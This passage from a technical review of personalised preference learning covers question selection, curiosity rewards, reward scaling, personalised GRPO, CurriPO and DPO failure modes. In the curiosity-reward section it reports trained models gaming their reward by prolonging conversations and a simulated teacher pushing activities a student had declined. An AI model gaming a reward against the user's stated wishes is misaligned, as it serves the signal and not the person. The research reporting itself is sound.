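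In simulated robot-control tasks, this needed half as many labels as random questions to reach the same performance. Poddar and colleagues suggest applying it to language models but tested it only on the control tasks. For language, they describe a fixed survey from which each user would answer two to eight questions. A longer survey is worthwhile when answers contain random errors. When they reversed some of the labels, accuracy was higher for users who had answered more questions.

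PReF chooses its questions one at a time. For each pair already asked, let φ be the difference between the two responses' component scores and p the predicted probability of choosing the first. PReF calculates

H = Σ p(1 − p) φφᵀ + cI

where c is the strength of the penalty on large weights and I is the identity matrix. H records how much the answers so far reveal about each combination of components. The uncertainty about a possible next pair is proportional to √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), and PReF looks for the pair with the highest value.

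Suppose a user has labelled four pairs that differed by 1 point in length and not at all in formality, each with p at 50%, and c is 1. The uncertainty about another such pair is √(1/2), or 0.71, while the uncertainty about a pair that differs only by 1 point in formality is 1. PReF therefore selects a pair that differs in formality next. It can also generate a new pair of responses that differ as much as possible in the most uncertain direction.

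With simulated users, 15 questions chosen in this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. At half a minute per label, this cuts the time from over 20 minutes to about seven and a half. The saving depends on the components capturing what the user cares about. If they miss something, PReF can't detect that it should ask about it.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) plans the questions before the user answers any. Its system personalises image generation by asking users to pick the best of four images. Each choice can give up to two bits of information, twice the maximum from a choice between two.

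The method maximises Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of answers would determine the user's weights. This normally depends on how likely the user is to pick each image, which the system doesn't know yet, so it treats all four as equally likely. The information from a question then depends on how much the four images differ in the features that describe them. The system trains four policies that write image prompts one phrase at a time, so that together their prompts produce informative comparisons, rather than searching every possible set of images. With a fixed vocabulary, a standard algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best possible value for this problem.

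GPT-4.1-mini simulated users who liked ten visual styles. After 300 choices, the reward correctly predicted 60.4% of further choices with planned questions and 51.1% with random ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Planned questions did better for seven styles and worse for three, including the forest style, where accuracy was 45.0% with planned questions and 67.8% with random ones. Average accuracy with planned questions was already near 60% after 60 choices, so the next 240 added little.

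The comparison probably overstates the advantage of planned questions. Schacht and colleagues tested each reward on questions produced in the same way as its training questions, and a choice among very different images may be easier to predict. In a separate experiment, they used the same kind of test pairs for both approaches, and planning again led to more accurate rewards. However, the simulated users in that experiment had exactly the type of reward that the method assumes. The paper shows example images from a preliminary trial with one real person but gives no accuracy figures for it.

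These studies of question selection all use random questions as the baseline. A developer could instead find pairs on which the population is evenly split and show the same ones to every new user. This would avoid most uninformative questions without any calculation for each person, and might achieve much of the same reduction in labels.

### Learning about the user in conversation

A new user may not have to label anything if the system can learn about them as they talk. An open question can also reveal more than a choice between two responses, because the user can answer in a whole sentence. Wan, Wu and colleagues train a language model to seek out information about the user in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025).

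During training, a separate model reads the conversation after every turn and estimates the probability of each type of user. The policy receives its usual reward for the conversation, plus an extra one equal to

p(true type, after this turn) − p(true type, before this turn)

Suppose a user is equally likely to be either of two types, and their reply to a question raises the probability of the correct type from 50% to 90%. The policy receives a reward of 0.4 for that turn and can receive at most 0.1 more over the rest of the conversation. It gains by asking early, and further questions add little once the user's type is clear.

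Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding how far each turn's estimate was above chance, without subtracting the previous turn's estimate. A policy that reached 90% would then receive a reward of 0.4 on every later turn, and the trained model learned to prolong conversations. Another version rewarded the policy whenever the separate model became more certain, even if its estimate was wrong. This led a simulated teacher to push hands-on activities on a student who had said they preferred stories, apparently because that made the student's type look clearer.

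In the main test, a language model taught simulated students, each with one of two learning styles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the conversations. The table shows how often each version beat a model trained without the extra reward. The logarithmic version uses the change in log probability.

| Extra reward | Personalisation win rate | Conversation quality win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 75.25% | 40.25% |
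| Change in log-probability | 74% | 57.5% |
| Probability above chance, every turn | 63% | 40.5% |

In theory, a reward for changes in the estimate shouldn't alter which policy is best overall, only make it easier to find. In practice, the first version personalised well but lost most comparisons of conversation quality. The logarithmic version won on both personalisation and conversation quality. The model without the extra reward had an advantage on quality, because its ordinary reward had been learned from judgements made with the same instructions as the final evaluation.

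Instead of giving labels, new users spend conversation turns answering questions, which some may not want to do before getting help. The method also needs each user's true type during training to calculate the extra reward. This is easy to get for simulated users, but a developer would have to find out the types of real ones, perhaps by collecting preference labels from them.

The test has only two learning styles, so one direct question can identify a user's style. It therefore shows that a model can learn to ask, but not how many questions a varied population would require. Wan and colleagues also built a harder task, in which an adviser recommends exercise to simulated users with 20 attributes, five of which affect the right recommendation. A scripted adviser that chose its questions with a decision tree spent several turns separating the relevant attributes from the rest, and succeeded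 88% of the time.

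## Which methods train more stably

Training can fail while the system fits a reward to predict a user's choices, or only later, while it trains a policy to write responses the user likes. Failures in the first stage include VPL's posterior collapse and PReF's sensitivity to its starting values. In the second stage, one user's reward can dominate the updates to a shared policy, and the policy can fail to improve at all for users with unusual tastes.

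### Rewards on different scales

A policy that serves many users learns from all their rewards at once, so the rewards need to be of similar size. Poddar and colleagues found that VPL often produced rewards on very different scales for different values of z, the hidden variable for each user. But their example compares rewards of 100 and 50 with rewards of 50 and 0. The gap is 50 in both cases, so the rewards are shifted rather than rescaled, and the best policy is the same.

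The reward's scale also drifts when a user's choices are perfectly consistent. If a user picks the longer of two responses 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is 1. If the user always picks the longer response, a larger gap always fits better, as it does in DPO. The loss per label falls from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, so the gap keeps growing until training ends or a penalty on large rewards stops it. The size of the reward then depends on how consistent the user is and how long the reward model trained, and may have little to do with how much the user cares about length.

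If one user's reward gaps are ten times as large as everyone else's, that user's updates are also roughly ten times as large, so the shared policy learns mostly from that user. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy also restrains the policy less for that user. With a penalty weight of β = 1 and a reference policy that writes two responses equally often, a reward gap of 8 between them leads the trained policy to write the better one 99.97% of the time, compared with 73% for a gap of 1.

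VPL's fix replaces each reward with a probability. The new reward for a behaviour s is the average, over other behaviours s′ in the data, of the predicted probability that the user prefers s:

new reward(s, z) = average over s′ of σ(r(s, z) − r(s′, z))

Suppose one user's rewards for three behaviours are 0, 1 and 2, and another's are 0, 10 and 20. The new rewards are 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81 for the first user, and almost exactly 0, 0.5 and 1 for the second. The second user's range was ten times the first's and is now only 1.6 times. Adding a constant to all of a user's rewards no longer has any effect. The new reward is a Borda count based on predicted choices, so it measures how often a behaviour would be chosen over the others and loses some information about how much better it is.

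Poddar and colleagues report that this rescaling improved the policies in their maze and robot-arm tasks. The household tasks didn't need it, because multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which option has the highest reward.

Keeping rewards within fixed limits may also protect against outliers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that noisy or extreme scores can destabilise ordinary RLHF when rewards have no upper limit. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model used several stabilising techniques, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one was stable without them. The two tests used different policies, so reward model quality may not be the only reason for the difference. But personal reward models are often small and learn from few labels, which makes noisy scores more likely.

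### Comparing responses with a user group's past rewards

Some reinforcement learning algorithms rescale rewards automatically. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples a set of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Each response gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

usual advantage = (R − μ_set) / σ_set

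R is the response's reward, and μ_set and σ_set are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the set. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, compare each response instead with all the past rewards for users with similar preferences:

personalised advantage = (R − μ_users) / σ_users

Suppose rewards for one group of users have averaged 0.3 so far, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy generates four responses for a user in this group, and the rewards for these responses have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.071.

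| Reward | Usual advantage | Personalised advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |

The usual method discourages the weakest of the four responses, while the personalised method treats it as average for these users and reinforces the other three. For a group that usually gets rewards of about 0.8, the personalised method would discourage all four.

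Wang and colleagues argue that the usual method favours the majority because it mixes rewards from users with different preferences. But in their own definition of that method, every response in a set answers the same prompt for the same preference, so the set's mean reward doesn't mix preferences. Subtracting a different constant from every reward in a set also doesn't change the average direction of the update. The divisor probably matters more. The usual method's divisor enlarges small differences between nearly equal responses, while the personalised method's gives more influence to prompts where the responses differ substantially.

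Their numerical example doesn't show the benefit they describe. Responses either pass or fail, and the pass rates for three user groups are 10%, 50% and 90%. The average size of the usual advantage is 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6, so the middle group has the most influence. If the sets of responses are large and every prompt in a user group has the same pass rate, the usual and personalised formulas give identical advantages, so the imbalance remains. The formulas do differ for small sets. At a pass rate of 10%, all the responses in a set of four fail together 66% of the time. The usual advantages are then all zero, whereas the personalised ones are all −0.33.

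The main experiment used MovieLens, a dataset of people's film ratings. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was given several films and had to pick the one a person watched next. Wang and colleagues divided people into ten groups by age, gender and occupation. They also tested stratified GRPO, which calculates separate averages for each user group but uses only the current batch.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
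|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Stratified GRPO | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalised GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Personalised GRPO was about as accurate as VPL, but its accuracy varied much less across groups. It also learned faster than GRPO with all three models tested. Assigning people to groups at random removed the benefit, which therefore depends on meaningful groups. Very small groups also reduced accuracy because they contained too few examples.

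The experiment rewarded the policy mainly for naming the right film, and to a lesser extent for using the right format. It didn't infer a reward, so the results show how to optimise several groups' rewards together, without the errors that reward inference would add.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to write reviews and music descriptions. Personalised GRPO raised the Qwen model's ROUGE-1 score from 0.434 to 0.465 on music descriptions and from 0.608 to 0.614 on book reviews. A version of DPO that accounts for users' groups scored 0.385 and 0.499, respectively. But the comparison favoured the reinforcement learning methods because their training rewards included ROUGE.

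A long history also has a drawback. As the policy improves, the average still includes lower rewards from early in training, so ordinary responses start to score above it. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) handles rewards for agents in a similar way, separating a general reward from a personal one and keeping a running reference value for each user.

### Why an accurate reward can be hard to optimise

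Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't guarantee that the policy can learn from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still make training extremely slow. This happens when the reward variance is low, meaning that the responses the policy is likely to write all get nearly the same score. Small changes to the policy then barely affect its average reward, a situation the paper calls a flat landscape.

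Suppose the policy writes response A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%, and the user likes C best and B least. A reward model that scores C at 1, A at 0.01 and B at 0 ranks the responses perfectly, but the variance of its scores under this policy is only 0.001. If training samples eight responses per prompt, fewer than 1% of the sets will contain C, so training rarely includes the high reward. Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't make C appear more often.

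A less accurate reward model that scores A at 1 and both B and C at 0 has a variance of 0.25. It will move the policy from B to A much faster, although it will never lead it to C. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

In the example, this minimum is about six times as long for the accurate reward model, other things being equal.

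They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an existing reward model as the true reward in place of human preferences. One of the rewards they compared kept every ranking of the true reward but narrowed the differences between scores. The policy improved much more slowly with this reward than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. In the first two epochs, or passes through the data, one of these less accurate models even did better than the true reward.

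After one epoch, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures cover only a few reward models, including one built to be accurate but have low reward variance. Accuracy mattered more as training continued, because the inaccurate rewards stopped improving the policy sooner and could eventually make it worse.

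This helps explain why reward accuracy is a poor guide to how well the trained policy performs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also reports a weak link between the two. Accuracy is a better guide when a system only has to pick the best of several finished responses, because a perfect ranking is enough for that. Accuracy also depends on which responses are tested. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models correctly ranked 76% of pairs of existing responses, but only 59% of pairs generated by the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that accuracy on its pairs predicts results better than accuracy on other benchmarks, both for PPO and for picking the best response.

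Flat rewards are a particular problem for personalisation because every user's training usually starts from the same policy. If the policy sometimes writes in the way a user likes, reinforcement learning can make those responses more common. If it almost never does, the user benefits little, however accurate their reward is. Zhang and He found an extreme case of flat rewards, in which personal reward models gave nearly identical scores to every response.

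### Using one user's policy to reach another

Different tastes can also help with this problem, because a policy trained for one user may be a good starting point for another. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, use this idea in a method called CurriPO. It begins with a reward model for each user and one untrained policy, then repeats these steps:

1. Run every saved policy briefly and score its behaviour with every user's reward. Express each score as a percentile of the scores for behaviour in the dataset.
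2. Find each user's best saved policy, and set aside users whose best policy is below the 60th percentile.
3. Of the remaining users, choose the one whose best policy has the lowest percentile.
4. Train that policy further on the user's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started, and save the result.

For example, if users want a robot to run at different speeds, CurriPO may first train a slow runner and then use it as the starting point for a faster one. After each round, it may be able to train a policy for a user it had set aside, and it can reuse an earlier reward from a better starting point. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that scores highest on their own reward.

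Kim and Choi tested CurriPO in simulated robot control with scripted users. In the simplest task, each user wanted HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, to move at a particular speed. Satisfaction was 1 at exactly that speed and fell towards 0 as the gap between the actual and desired speeds grew. The table gives satisfaction on this task when the users' labels contained no errors.

| Method | Average satisfaction, 12 users | Worst-served of 12 users | Average satisfaction, 100 users | Training time, 12 users | Training time, 100 users |
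|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards and reinforcement learning | 0.341 | 0.018 | 0.352 | 2.6 hours | 22 hours |
| The same, with a bonus for exploring | 0.388 | 0.002 | 0.344 | 3.4 hours | 28 hours |
| VPL | 0.209 | 0.002 | 0.208 | 3.5 hours | 28 hours |
| CPL | 0.188 | 0.006 | 0.173 | 5.6 hours | 47 hours |
| IPL | 0.295 | 0.089 | 0.299 | 5.7 hours | 48 hours |
| CurriPO | 0.514 | 0.348 | 0.512 | 1.1 hours | 1.6 hours |

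CurriPO takes little longer with 100 users than with 12 because it doesn't train a policy for each user. Its limit on simulator practice allows about 24 rounds of training, whereas the conventional approach trains 100 policies from scratch.

The separate reward models had to predict at least 90% of held-out choices correctly, and Kim and Choi put their rewards on a common scale, so poor accuracy and mismatched scales are unlikely to explain why ordinary reinforcement learning did badly for some users. Longer training did not help users who wanted a speed of 5, whose satisfaction stayed at 0.001 even with 3.2 million practice steps instead of the usual 1.2 million. CurriPO reached 0.445 for them. When Kim and Choi shuffled the order of CurriPO's intermediate steps, satisfaction fell to 0.128, so starting from other users' policies helps much more if the intermediate steps come in the right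 order.

Separate rewards scored higher on average than the two direct methods, CPL and IPL, but IPL treated users more evenly. The worst-served user did better under IPL than under separate rewards. IPL also had a higher geometric mean (0.251 against 0.183), a measure that falls sharply if any user gets almost nothing. Which method looks more reliable depends on whether average satisfaction matters more than the number of users left with almost nothing.

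The methods in the comparison with direct methods differed in more than whether they inferred a reward. CPL and IPL learned only from recorded movements, while the reinforcement learning policies could train in the simulator. Kim and Choi also trained a separate VPL policy for each user, whereas Poddar and colleagues trained one shared policy. VPL inferred each user's reward from eight labelled pairs, so some of its shortfall may come from a less accurate reward.

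CurriPO's results varied more between runs than those of separate reinforcement learning, with standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.004 respectively for the 12 users. Its lead over separate rewards narrowed to 0.386 against 0.311 when the labels contained errors. The lead remained large with 100 users.

Kim and Choi leave tests on language models and real users for future work. A language model may well have the same difficulty with tastes it rarely satisfies, but CurriPO needs reward models that are accurate for every user. In the tests on PRISM's real users, most personal reward models scored well below 90%.

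### What goes wrong in direct training

Direct methods don't have to discover good responses by trial and error, but they learn only from the responses in the labelled data. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time, and all of a user's labels compare A with B. A policy that writes A, B and C 89.1%, 9.9% and 1% of the time has the same DPO loss as one that writes them 45%, 5% and 50% of the time, because the odds between A and B are 9 to 1 in both cases. The second policy writes C half the time, even though the labels contain no evidence that the user likes it.

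Reinforcement learning can distinguish between these policies because it uses each policy's own responses to calculate the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The divergence is 0.36 for the first policy and 1.80 for the second, so the second is worse unless the reward model scores C highly.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a general result about coverage. DPO is guaranteed to approach the best policy only if the reference policy gives a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might write. For the two-stage method, covering the responses of policies that stay close to the reference is enough. This condition is still demanding, because even a policy with a small overall divergence from the reference can make a few rare responses far more common, and the reward model may score those responses wrongly.

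Song and colleagues also propose a compromise called HyPO, which trains on the labels with DPO but samples the policy's own responses to control its divergence from the reference policy. These samples need no labels or reward model. On the TL;DR summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy. A personalised version could be useful, since a user's few labelled pairs cover very little of what a policy might write for them.

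Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that DPO can make the preferred response less likely even with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely.

This happens because language models represent words as lists of numbers. Suppose the first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.5, 0.5). Training pushes the model in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, −0.5). Each word's score changes by the dot product of its numbers with this direction, which is +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −1 for "Never". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most, because the subtraction largely cancels what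 "No" and "Never" have in common and the remainder happens to point towards agreement.

The same thing can happen with full responses. When Razin and colleagues used direct training to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented this by removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations inside the model. This worked better than the common remedy of adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

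Removing similar pairs could make personalisation worse. A formal and an informal version of the same answer are a good test of whether a user likes formality because they are otherwise alike. Razin and colleagues didn't study personal preferences, so it is unclear how often such pairs would cause problems in training.

A falling probability can also be a good sign, because the best response may be missing from the data, as Song and colleagues point out. If a user prefers a 60-word summary to a 100-word one but would like 30 words best, a good policy should make both labelled summaries less likely. DPO can do this when it generalises correctly from one response to another. But it can easily generalise too far, as it did when personalised DPO wrote empty summaries for users who liked short ones.

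### Training on the same reward with GRPO and DPO

Most comparisons of direct training with reinforcement learning also change where the training signal comes from. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward model for both. The model, also called P-GenRM, reads three of a user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a list of scoring criteria, and then scores each response. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on Chatbot Arena conversations, with GRPO for reinforcement learning and DPO for direct training. In GRPO, P-GenRM scored the policy's own responses, and in DPO it chose the preferred response in each pair.

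Three language models then judged how well the responses suited each user, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Policy | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no further training | 2.954 | 2.939 to 2.969 |
| Llama 70B, no further training | 3.156 | 3.138 to 3.174 |
| Llama 8B, DPO with P-GenRM | 3.316 | 3.303 to 3.329 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO with P-GenRM | 3.354 | 3.334 to 3.374 |

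Both methods raised the 8B model's score above that of a model almost nine times its size. GRPO's lead over DPO was 0.04 points, about a tenth of what either method gained over the untrained model. Among the judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave GRPO higher average scores, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored DPO slightly higher.

Choosing between GRPO and DPO therefore made little difference here once both could use the same reward. DPO still depended on P-GenRM for its labels, so this result doesn't show that developers can skip reward inference. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train a policy on a pooled reward for comparison, so we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from personalisation.

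The narrow confidence intervals are also weak evidence of stable training. Zhang and colleagues ran the evaluation five times on the same trained policies, so the intervals measure how much the scores vary when the policies generate new answers and the judges score them. Measuring how reliably GRPO and DPO train would require training several policies with each method and comparing the results.
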